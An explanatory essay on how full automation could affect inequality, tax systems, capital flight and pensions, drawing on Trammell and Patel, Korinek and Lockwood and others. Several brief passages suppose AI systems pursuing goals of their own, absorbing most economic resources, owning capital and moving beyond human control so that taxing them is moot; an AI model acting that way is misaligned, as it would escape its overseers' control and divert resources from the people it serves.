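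If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 percent. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient to go above 0.75, because poorer households mostly own things that automation would not make more productive. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half the wealth of the poorest half is real estate, usually as part of a family home.

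A modest house can't be used to make chips, robots or energy, and billionaires won't bid for it. Trammell and Patel give the example of single-family homes around Kansas City. Very little of the price of such a house is for the land itself, since the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers pay mostly for the building, which wears out, or for being near other people, which would matter less if nobody had to commute to a job. Owning a house protects people from rising rents, so it is better protection against poverty than against falling behind in wealth. But many owners would still have mortgage payments to make after their wages stopped.

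### How the gap could keep widening

Piketty's account of inequality starts from the observation that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. Trammell and Patel argue that capital's dependence on labor used to limit the resulting inequality. When the rich accumulated machines that needed workers, returns fell and wages rose, as with the hammers and carpenters. This limit would disappear if machines no longer needed workers.

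Wages have also let people without capital acquire some. Suppose a small owner has $100,000 and a large owner has $10 million, or 100 times as much. Both earn a 10 percent return each year and reinvest half of it. The table shows how many times richer the large owner would be later, first with wages and then in three cases without them.

| Case | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Small owner also saves $5,000 a year from wages | 59 | 52 |
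| No wages | 100 | 100 |
| No wages; large owner reinvests 80% of returns, small owner 20% | 417 | 1,743 |
| The same, but large owner earns 12% and small owner 8% | 665 | 4,424 |

Without wages, people who own little would stop catching up with those who own more. Trammell and Patel think inequality would then settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone also paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return, and suffered no sudden losses. Differences in saving alone would push it higher. People who kept saving more than others, for whatever reason, would end up among the richest and pull further ahead.

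Albrecht's doubt that capital can grow without limit applies here too. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want about 3 percent a year to put off spending, a new machine is worth buying only if it brings in more than 33 percent of its price every year, however many machines already exist. A robot that could build several copies of itself in a year would easily earn that much at first, but nobody knows for how long.

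If accumulation did stop, people could still save from their wages, so the gap would be less likely to grow without limit. But inequality could rise a great deal before then. If capital's share of income reached 70 percent, that 70 percent would be distributed about as unequally as wealth.

### Companies that small investors cannot buy

Large investors have long been able to earn more than small ones. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns, and attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could give everyone a good manager, but some investments would remain closed to small investors.

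Companies often grow fastest while they are young and private, when the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. A likely reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can inspect the technology before they buy, while the public has to guess and so will pay less. At present, this arrangement at least lets some founders become richer than people who inherited their money. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the gains would go only to investors.

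Since the essay appeared, two of the most important private AI companies have gone public. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors, Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Many other people will probably come to own shares through the index funds in their retirement accounts, which Revell (2026) discusses in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*.

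Most of Anthropic's growth in value had already happened by the time its shares were listed. They opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company was therefore worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The sale covered little more than 5 percent of the company, so individual investors could get only about 1 percent of it at that price. SpaceX's listing made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026).

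Trammell had already become less worried about private companies by June 2026. In a conversation with Patel and Imas, Trammell said that, leaving out tiny companies, private ones made up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, and that investing in the whole economy would probably keep getting easier. AI might help by doing the paperwork that discourages companies from going public. This weakens the case for expecting unequal returns, but people would still save unequally, and unequal saving alone raised the gap in the table from 100 to 1,743.

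### Would today's ranks become permanent?

Rudolf Laine, who writes about the politics of AI, expects the order of rich and poor to become fixed. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can move up by working hard or having a good idea. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. The second row of the table shows this case, in which the large owner stays 100 times richer forever. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen instead, but in both accounts someone who starts with nothing cannot catch up.

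Family fortunes have usually shrunk because heirs spent or divided them. Alexander notes that if each generation has four children, a grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But if a fortune grows fast enough, each heir can still end up richer than their parent was. At 8 percent a year, a fortune grows tenfold in 30 years, so each of four children would inherit two and a half times what their parent started with. Trammell and Patel add that rich families may put more of their wealth into trusts that prevent heirs from spending it quickly. If an heir did squander a fortune, neither the heir nor the heir's children could ever earn another.

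People who live on government payments could also save. In Alexander's example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives $50,000. Someone who invests half of that would have $25 million a year later, 500 times the annual payment. But a billionaire would have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much as the saver. Saving would therefore create large differences in wealth among people who began with nothing, and between older and younger generations, without bringing any of them closer to the billionaires.

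Politics is more likely to change how people rank by wealth. Alexander thinks voters who accept large fortunes while economic growth depends on them may be less generous toward immortal plutocrats who no longer work. He thinks a democracy would quite likely tax such fortunes down.

Trammell and Patel's forecast also relies on today's property rights surviving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks those assumptions describe an impossible world. If machines did everything, including governing and fighting, human owners would have enormous wealth but no power to defend it. Groups in that position have often lost their property. Governments might take the owners' wealth, or AIs might come to own the capital themselves.

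This is a strong objection to predictions about which families will own galaxies, but a weaker one for the first decades after full automation, when courts and share registers would probably still work much as they do today. It also isn't reassuring for people without capital, because anyone powerful enough to ignore a billionaire's claims could ignore a pensioner's too.

### Countries with little AI of their own

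Trammell and Patel say that over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had many workers and few machines, so importing equipment and know-how could quickly make those workers much more productive. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), whom Trammell and Patel cite, pointed out that this advantage disappears when capital can easily replace labor. A factory that needs no workers produces no more in Nigeria than in Germany, and cheap labor gives investors no reason to choose Nigeria. A country's income then depends mainly on how much capital its people own. If one country has 20 times as much capital per person as another and both grow at the same rate, it stays 20 times as rich.

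Some countries could still grow by selling natural resources. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workers. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, so the poorest countries would get roughly that share even if they owned every mine and oil field. Foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

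Imas also worries that rich countries could use automation to make the goods they now import, so poor countries would lose customers. However, Imas thinks some countries might skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany. A clinic with a good AI doctor could improve people's health even if their country owned no part of the company behind the AI. Such benefits would raise living standards without closing the income gap.

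Trammell advises these countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, through a state fund or by helping citizens buy shares, while still training workers in case AGI takes longer than expected. If returns were 30 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to almost $14,000 in ten years. But the countries that would gain most from buying early have little money to invest. Investing $1,000 for each Nigerian, for example, would cost about $230 billion, most of what Nigeria produces in a year.

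### Whether owners or customers keep the gains

The companies that develop a technology usually keep only a small part of what it is worth. Most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail. In the conversation with Patel, Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the money. AI will be more like electricity if anyone can soon get a model nearly as good as the best one. Imas mentioned a lag of six to nine months between the best models and those that anyone can download.

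But competition between models would not spread the gains to everyone. They could go to the owners of the companies that use AI or of the chips it runs on. Patel observed that renting an H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared since. Patel attributed the increase to improved models, which had made the chip's computing time more valuable. Competition might lower the profits of AI companies while the owners of scarce hardware earned more.

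Where competition does lower prices, it helps people in proportion to what they have to spend. If everything became 90 percent cheaper, $10,000 in savings would buy what $100,000 buys today, but someone with no savings and no income still couldn't buy anything. Mowshowitz makes this point against people who expect free markets alone to solve the problem. The prices that matter most to the poor may also fall the least, since more machines do not produce more land to live on.

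Trammell also sees a drawback to making AI companies compete as hard as possible, because a company with rivals close behind has less time to make its systems safe. A company with a large lead could still benefit the public if its shares were widely held.

### Falling behind and being poor

In the last row of the table, the large owner becomes thousands of times richer than the small one, but the small owner's wealth more than doubles. Patel objects to inequality on that scale even if everyone lives well. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a world where other people own galaxies in return for a thousand times today's wealth and an end to aging, but he worries that the very rich could turn their money into political power. Neither view implies that poverty is unavoidable in a rich automated economy.

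Laine has estimated how much growth it would take for charity alone to make everyone rich. Suppose American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to the rest of the world. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, to about 70,000 times its present level, for that 1 percent to provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about 560 years at 2 percent growth a year, 42 years at 30 percent, and four years if wealth doubled every three months. Laine measures wealth by how much of what people need it can buy, so a fortune in robots would count only as far as it could provide things like food and housing.

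Providing everyone with a modest income would take much less growth. The world now produces about $14,000 worth of goods and services per person each year. If it produced ten times as much for the same number of people, a tenth of the total would be enough to pay everyone $14,000 a year. At 30 percent growth a year, that would be possible in about nine years, if the owners gave up the money or a government could collect it.

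## How a state would raise the money

Governments already redistribute a great deal of money, but they raise most of it by taxing work. In the United States, about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, through payroll taxes and most of the income tax (Korinek and Lockwood, *The future of tax policy*, 2026).

### Why taxing wages would stop working

The revenue from a tax on wages, as a share of output, is the tax rate multiplied by labor's share of income. A 30 percent tax raises 18 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but only 3 percent when it is 10 percent. A government could raise the rate, but people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that any rate could bring in:

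maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their hours when the part of their pay they keep falls by 1 percent. If ε is one half, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent. When labor's share is 10 percent, it can raise at most 9.5 percent, and the government would have to take 95 percent of every wage to raise that much. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP.

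Wage taxes can raise more money even as labor's share of income falls, if the economy grows enough. If output grew tenfold while labor's share fell from 60 to 10 percent, a 30 percent wage tax would bring in two thirds more than before. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also relies on growth to argue against rebuilding the tax system now. ITIF calculates that labor's share would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year to push American tax revenue below its starting level of $4.7 trillion, and to about 21 percent within ten years to keep revenue below that level. Labor's share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new occupations, as they have before, and warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage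 investment and research.

ITIF's calculation does not adjust for inflation, so its threshold of 21 percent is too low. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, the same method shows that revenue would buy less after ten years than at the start if the labor share fell below 39 percent. Even that fall would be unprecedented, so ITIF is right that an ordinary disruption would not ruin the tax base. But its forecast depends on workers having new jobs to go to, and under full automation they might not.

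Public finances could come under strain much earlier. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 EU countries, where governments mostly tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in private firms and another 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the annual deficit also grows, by nearly 1 percent of output, because income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital and people want more public services as they get richer. If governments kept services at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of output. But if foreigners supplied all the new machines, the deficit would grow even with services held at that level, because much of the income would leave the country untaxed.

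In the main scenario, cash benefits also grow as fast as the economy. Bastani and colleagues find that governments could offset the strain on their budgets by raising benefits only in line with prices or wages. The budget would then balance because people who live on benefits would have fallen behind everyone else.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood expect the tax system to need two changes. The first would come when machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on consumption, such as American sales taxes and Europe's value-added tax (VAT), would then replace taxes on wages as the main source of revenue.

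A consumption tax reaches wealth as well as wages. Suppose a government adds 25 percent to all prices. A worker who earns $50,000 can now buy what $40,000 used to buy, and a retired investor with $1 million can buy what $800,000 used to buy. The effect on them is the same as if the government had taken 20 percent of the worker's pay and 20 percent of the investor's fortune. In general, a consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t ÷ (1 + t) on wages plus a one-time tax of t ÷ (1 + t) on existing wealth. As wages dwindle, nearly all the revenue comes from wealth.

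Unlike a tax on investment income, a steady consumption tax does not discourage saving. With the 25 percent tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10 percent and buy $88 worth next year, which is still 10 percent more. If the government instead took half of all investment income, waiting a year would bring only 5 percent more, and the loss would compound. After 30 years, the $100 would grow to $432 rather than $1,745. Korinek and Lockwood therefore advise against taxing the normal return on capital, the return investors need to make an investment worthwhile, as long as a consumption tax can raise enough.

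In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model of an economy without labor, nothing limits how high the consumption tax can go. A government could keep raising it, pay the revenue back in equal amounts, and bring everyone's consumption close to equal without slowing growth. Real consumption taxes have limits because people evade them, trade on black markets, or make things at home that they would otherwise buy. A family might wash dishes by hand because the government taxes dishwashers but not spare time. Once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return as a second-best way to redistribute.

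The rates would be high by today's standards. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. Raising 40 percent of GDP to support many more people would take a rate of 60 percent. The highest standard VAT rate in the EU is Hungary's 27 percent.

A flat consumption tax by itself takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend a larger share of their income. An equal payment to everyone can more than make up for this. If the tax rate is 25 percent and each person receives $10,000, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods receives $5,000 more than they pay in tax, while someone who buys $1 million worth pays $240,000 more than they receive. A government could also tax each person's total spending, measured as income minus net saving, at rates that rise with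 the amount.

A tax on spending raises little from fortunes that are mostly left unspent. An investor who owns $100 billion and spends $100 million a year is taxed each year on a thousandth of the fortune. In theory the government can collect the rest when somebody eventually spends the money, but Trammell and Patel point out that the rich can shift their spending to years when taxes are low, unless the state can commit to a rate. Until the money is spent, the investor also keeps control of the companies they own, along with whatever political influence that brings.

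The move to consumption taxes might be less of a shock than it sounds. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that most rich countries already have a VAT, and that tax breaks for saving already make the American income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, is also less worried about taxing capital. Most countries tax dividends and profits, contrary to standard theory, and Weinzierl thinks this is because such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. In a very rich automated economy, losing some investment would matter less and legitimacy would matter more. This plausibly explains why voters want capital taxes, but not how high a government should set them. Weinzierl worries most about displaced workers, and would rather use the revenue to subsidize work than to pay everyone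 an income.

### When people no longer consume most of the output

The second change would come if AI systems absorbed most of the economy's resources, for example by building ever more data centers and power plants. This could happen because the systems were pursuing goals of their own, or because a few human owners already had everything they wanted to buy and reinvested the rest. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. Today's corporate taxes would miss much of it too, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, and a company that reinvests nearly everything may report little profit. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the government would have to tax the capital itself.

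One paper compares choosing a tax rate to harvesting a growing tree. In its model, an AI system owns all the capital and people live entirely on tax revenue. Each year the system uses some of its resources for its own purposes, and the government can't tax those resources. The government takes a fixed percentage of the rest, and the system reinvests what remains after tax. The table shows the revenue when capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

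| Yearly tax on capital | Revenue in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 177 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 17 | 291 |
| 11% | 13 | 24 | 89 |
| 20% | 24 | 17 | 7 |

A 20 percent tax brings in the most at first but shrinks the capital, and a 1 percent tax brings in less than a 4 percent tax in all three years. The best rate depends on how much people care about the future. In Korinek and Lockwood's simple case, it equals the human discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it. Economists commonly put this at about 4 percent. Because the government collects the tax on the whole stock of capital, a 4 percent rate here takes almost a quarter of each year's growth.

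The best rate does not depend on how fast the capital grows if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. Fast growth is a reason to wait, because whatever the government leaves alone will multiply. It is also a reason to take more now, because people will be much richer later and will need the money less. In this case the two reasons cancel exactly. If additional consumption loses its value faster than that, the second reason is stronger. Using one standard estimate of people's preferences and growth of 20 percent, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent.

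The model applies only if people can still tax the AI system. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if AI had moved beyond human control, and asks why such a system would "allow" anyone to tax it. The objection is convincing for that case, but the model is still useful where humans remain in charge. Courts could enforce the tax against a few human owners who reinvest nearly everything. A government or charity that ran an AI system for the public's benefit would face the same choice each year between paying out and reinvesting. In either case, the model is a better guide to how to choose a rate than to what the rate should be, since rates of 4 and 11 percent lead to very different results.

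### Tokens, robots, chips and land

Politicians mostly propose narrower taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including fees for the water data centers use, tariffs on chips and a tax on robotaxis. Proposals in Congress range from taxing AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to taxing the energy that data centers use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Under one bill, a token tax would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

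Korinek and Lockwood judge such taxes by whether they fall on something people consume or on something firms need for production.

| Tax on | While people consume most of the output | Once AI systems absorb most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and robot services that households buy | Useful, as part of a general consumption tax | Raises little |
| Tokens that businesses buy | Harmful, because it makes production less efficient | Raises little |
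| Robots, chips and data centers | Slows investment; a last resort | Becomes a main source of revenue |
| Land and other things in fixed supply | Useful, but the amount is limited | Still useful |
| Monopoly profits and other economic rent | Useful where the government can identify it | Still useful |

A token tax on businesses does harm because it can pile up along a supply chain. If a farm, a mill and a bakery all use AI, the price of bread includes the tax three times. A company that owns all three and uses less outside software gets an unjustified advantage. VAT avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases, and a token tax could do the same.

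*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favors token taxes because the tax rises with use and governments can audit the amounts. The government would have to choose carefully between a fixed fee and a percentage of the price. A fee of 1 cent on tokens that cost $1 is a 1 percent tax, but if the price fell by nine tenths each year, the same fee would be a 10 percent tax after one year and 100 percent after two.

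Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, rank the token tax as the least effective way of reducing inequality in the long run. AI software can run on any suitable machine, so once it is plentiful, most income goes to the owners of the scarce chips and robots, and a token tax misses them. Growiec and colleagues would therefore tax that hardware and share the proceeds. Their framework follows who receives income and leaves out how owners would respond to the tax, while Korinek and Lockwood put that response at the center. The two papers agree that a government would eventually have to tax machines directly, but Korinek and Lockwood would wait longer, because they expect an early tax to reduce the number of machines. They compare taxing AI hardware now to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid position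 on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.)

Korinek and Lockwood note that an early tax on robots might lead inventors to work on machines that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. This can help only while human work is still worth a good deal. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

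Robots are also hard to define. South Korea's "robot tax", often called the world's first, was really a change to a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites research that casts doubt on whether governments could define or administer a true robot tax.

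A tax on land has neither of these problems. Owners can't respond to it by making less land or moving the land abroad. The same is true of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and to some extent of data that nobody else can collect. Income from such things is largely economic rent, meaning income above what was needed to prompt an investment or activity. A government could take nearly all of this rent without discouraging anything useful.

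Identifying rent is much harder in business. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail and one pays back $110 million. The successful company seems to have earned an enormous rent, but the investors made only 10 percent on their $100 million. A 90 percent tax on that company's $100 million gain would leave them with $20 million, and few people would invest on those terms. In theory a government can solve this by refunding the same share of losses as it takes of gains, but this is difficult in practice.

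Taxes on land and other natural resources wouldn't raise enough money alone, because they can't take more than the resources earn. If a field rents for $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, so taxing away all of those earnings would raise a fifth of what American governments collect today. Land in cities would add to this, but it would lose value if firms could easily operate anywhere. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to rise a great deal if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet, which could take a long time.

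### Taxing fortunes that can leave

Trammell and Patel favor high taxes on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, even though they expect these taxes to do more damage than they would today. When machines can build more machines, growth depends on how much their owners reinvest. If the tax lowered capital's growth from 30 percent a year to 20 percent, capital would reach 38 times its starting size after 20 years instead of 190 times.

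Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they want ownership itself to be widespread. A flat consumption tax can equalize what people buy, but it leaves companies in the hands of whoever saved the most, and they think those owners would also gain political power. If everyone is to live on payments from a few owners, they argue, the state might as well own all the capital, which would be an alternative to taxing it. Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that redistributes consumption while slowing growth the least, so the two pairs disagree partly about the purpose of a tax system.

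Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidize small ones. About half of the money people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing living people's capital.

The greatest obstacle to any of this is that capital can move to another country. Investors already respond to taxes mostly by building the next factory elsewhere, and full automation would make capital shift much faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment into the other. With a return of 5 percent a year, it takes most of a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, but with a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

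The short life of AI hardware would speed this up further. Trammell and Patel give 5 to 10 percent a year as the old rule of thumb for how fast capital loses value. If chips lose 30 percent a year, a country where investors stopped replacing them would lose half the value of its chips in two years. A factory without workers also does not need a trained local workforce, so it could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

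Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax and punishing those that undercut it. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report their American customers. The threat worked because Switzerland depended more on American business than the United States did on Swiss banks. If capital grew very fast, a tax haven that attracted enough of it might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI could make cheating easier to detect and promises easier to enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

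Governments could also collect the money before anyone builds the machines. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by the AI Futures Project, in which countries would limit the total number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies couldn't avoid the fee by hiding profits abroad, because they would pay it before building. But this would also require an international agreement, because companies could otherwise build in a country that didn't charge for permits.

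A single country can maintain taxes on consumption more easily than taxes on capital, because consumption taxes depend on where people live and shop, and people move less readily than investments. This is a good practical reason to begin with consumption taxes, even for a government that wants to tax capital later.

Voters in California considered a tax on capital in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have taken a one-time 5 percent of the wealth of the state's billionaires, mostly to pay for health care. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that 52 percent voted against it, after opponents warned that the rich would leave and take their income taxes with them. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. Opponents had outspent supporters by ten to one, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion on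 such taxes in general. In the same election, voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. A national tax would also be harder for billionaires to escape, because leaving the United States is much harder than moving from California to Nevada.

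## What happens to pensions

Taxes on wages also pay for most public pensions in rich countries. Automation could therefore cut the incomes of people who retired long before a machine could do their job.

### Pensions paid out of wages

A pay-as-you-go pension comes out of the contributions of people who are working now. If the system neither saves nor borrows, then

contribution rate × wage bill = average pension × number of pensioners

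Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 a year each and contribute 20 percent of their wages to pensions. Their wage bill, the sum of their wages, is $5 million, so they contribute $1 million, which gives each of 40 pensioners $25,000 a year. If automation halves the wage bill, the same rate raises only $500,000, or $12,500 per pensioner. Keeping pensions at $25,000 would then require a higher rate, fewer pensioners or money from another source.

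| Response | Contribution rate | Pensioners | Average pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Cut pensions | 20% | 40 | $12,500 |
| Raise contributions | 40% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Raise the pension age | 20% | 20 | $25,000 |
| Cut pensions, while ten displaced workers retire early | 20% | 50 | $10,000 |

Raising the pension age usually helps fund pensions because people pay in for longer and draw a pension for fewer years. It would help less if machines had replaced workers, because those people would have no wages to contribute from.

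The country might still be much richer. Suppose automation doubles its output from $8 million to $16 million. The original pensions would fall from 12.5 percent of output to 6.25 percent. The country could afford them more easily, but the pension system would be short of money because it collects only from wages.

### Pensions paid out of assets

A funded pension pays out of assets bought with earlier contributions, so it doesn't depend on other people's wages. If automation raises the return on capital, the pension's holder gains, but how much depends on what they had saved before their wages stopped.

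A 30-year-old who has $20,000 in a retirement account, adds $6,000 a year and earns 5 percent after inflation would have about $730,000 at 67. If the same person lost their job at 30 and never added another dollar, they would have about $120,000. With a 10 percent return, they would have about $680,000, almost as much as if they had kept working and earned 5 percent. Someone who lost their job at 30 with no savings would have nothing in the account at either rate.

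A pension's value also depends on which assets it holds. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does. Higher rates help people who are about to buy bonds, but they lower the price of bonds people already own. A bond that pays 4 percent for 20 years loses almost a quarter of its price if rates rise to 6 percent. Shares in a company that AI drives out of business could lose all their value, but a fund that owns the whole stock market would probably also hold some of the companies that took the failed company's customers.

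In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 54 percent of American families had a retirement account, and the median balance among them was $87,000. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*, a large share of Americans have no source of retirement income besides the public pension.

### Social Security before any shock from AI

That public pension is Social Security, which also supports disabled workers and the families of workers who have died. In 2026, employers and employees each pay 6.2 percent of wages up to $184,500.

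Social Security pays benefits mostly from current taxes and draws on a reserve when its income falls short. According to the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the payroll tax raised $1.32 trillion from about 185 million workers in 2025. The program cost $1.61 trillion, or roughly $22,800 for each of its 70 million or so recipients. Interest and income tax on benefits covered $127 billion of the difference, and the other $160 billion came from the reserve. At the end of the year the reserve held $2.56 trillion, enough to cover about 19 months of costs.

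Social Security's reserves are shrinking. The program's costs have exceeded its tax revenue every year since 2010. The reserves consist of Treasury bonds, so the government has to raise the money when Social Security redeems them. Boccia (2026), of the Cato Institute, calculates that the shortfalls have added more than $1.5 trillion to the national debt.

Social Security's trustees expect its reserves for retirees and survivors to run out in the last quarter of 2032. Edwards (2026) explains in *1983 v. 2032* that the program may not borrow or use general tax revenue to cover a shortfall. Unless Congress acts, payments will drop automatically to what the program takes in, which would be 78 percent of promised benefits. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates in *Social Security Solvency Can Strengthen the Economy and Budget* that a typical couple retiring in 2033 would lose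 $18,400 a year.

None of this assumes that AI takes anyone's job. A Social Security spokesperson told Barron's that the Trustees make no explicit assumption about future technology, only an implicit one in their productivity forecast (O'Brien, 2025, *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner*).

If taxable wages had halved in 2025 and stayed there, Social Security's reserves would have lasted about three years. After that, the payroll tax would have paid for only about two fifths of benefits, and Congress would have had to raise the tax rate to around 30 percent to pay them in full. In the most disruptive of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, the number of workers ends up 6 percent lower than it would otherwise be, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Losing 6 percent of taxable pay would have cost Social Security $79 billion in 2025 and increased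 that year's shortfall by half.

### Wages that the tax no longer reaches

Social Security has already lost part of its tax base in a similar way. When Congress last overhauled the program, in 1983, 90 percent of American wages were below the cap on taxable wages. The figure is now 82.5 percent.

The cap rises automatically with average wages, but the share of pay that is taxed still falls if pay grows fastest at the top. Suppose nine workers earn $50,000 each, a tenth earns $150,000, and the cap is $100,000. The tax covers $550,000 of the $600,000 they earn, or 92 percent. Now the tenth worker's pay doubles to $300,000. Average pay rises by a quarter, which raises the cap to $125,000. The tax covers $575,000 out of $750,000, or 77 percent. Total pay has grown by 25 percent and taxable pay by less than 5 percent.

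Edwards reports that the authors of the 1983 reform forecast average wage growth fairly well but did not foresee who would get it. The earnings of the 6 percent of workers above the cap grew by 62 percent, and those of everyone else by 17 percent. If the tax still covered 90 percent of wages, it would have raised about $120 billion more in 2025. (Edwards, who starts from a lower figure for revenue, puts the loss at $112 billion.)

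The growth of pay above the cap removed about a twelfth of the payroll tax base over four decades. Automation could remove more, because the tax doesn't apply to profits, dividends or capital gains. If labor's share of income fell from 60 to 40 percent, the base would shrink by a third relative to the economy.

Edwards names wage inequality and the recession of 2007–09 as the two main reasons the 1983 reform fell short. That probably overstates the role of inequality. Social Security's actuaries, cited by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, estimate that gradually raising the cap until 90 percent of wages were taxed again would close about 22 percent of the program's 75-year gap, or 28 percent if people earned no additional pension on the newly taxed pay. Most of the rest has to do with aging, since Americans are having fewer children and the large generation born after the Second World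 War has retired.

### Why higher productivity would close little of the gap

AI could also help Social Security by making workers more productive and raising the wages it taxes. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates the effect in *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security* (Shin, 2025). The estimate assumes that AI raises productivity by more than twice as much as the group expects, which adds 0.1 percentage points a year to real wage growth. Under that assumption, the average wage in 2100 is 7 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and the program's 75-year gap shrinks from 4.20 percent of taxable pay to 4.05 percent. The reserves still run out in 2034.

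The effect is small because new pensions rise with wages. When Social Security works out a new retiree's pension, it adjusts their past earnings for the general growth of wages. If wages are twice as high, workers contribute twice as much, but their first pension payments are also twice as high. The program gains only because it raises pensions in line with prices, not wages, after people retire.

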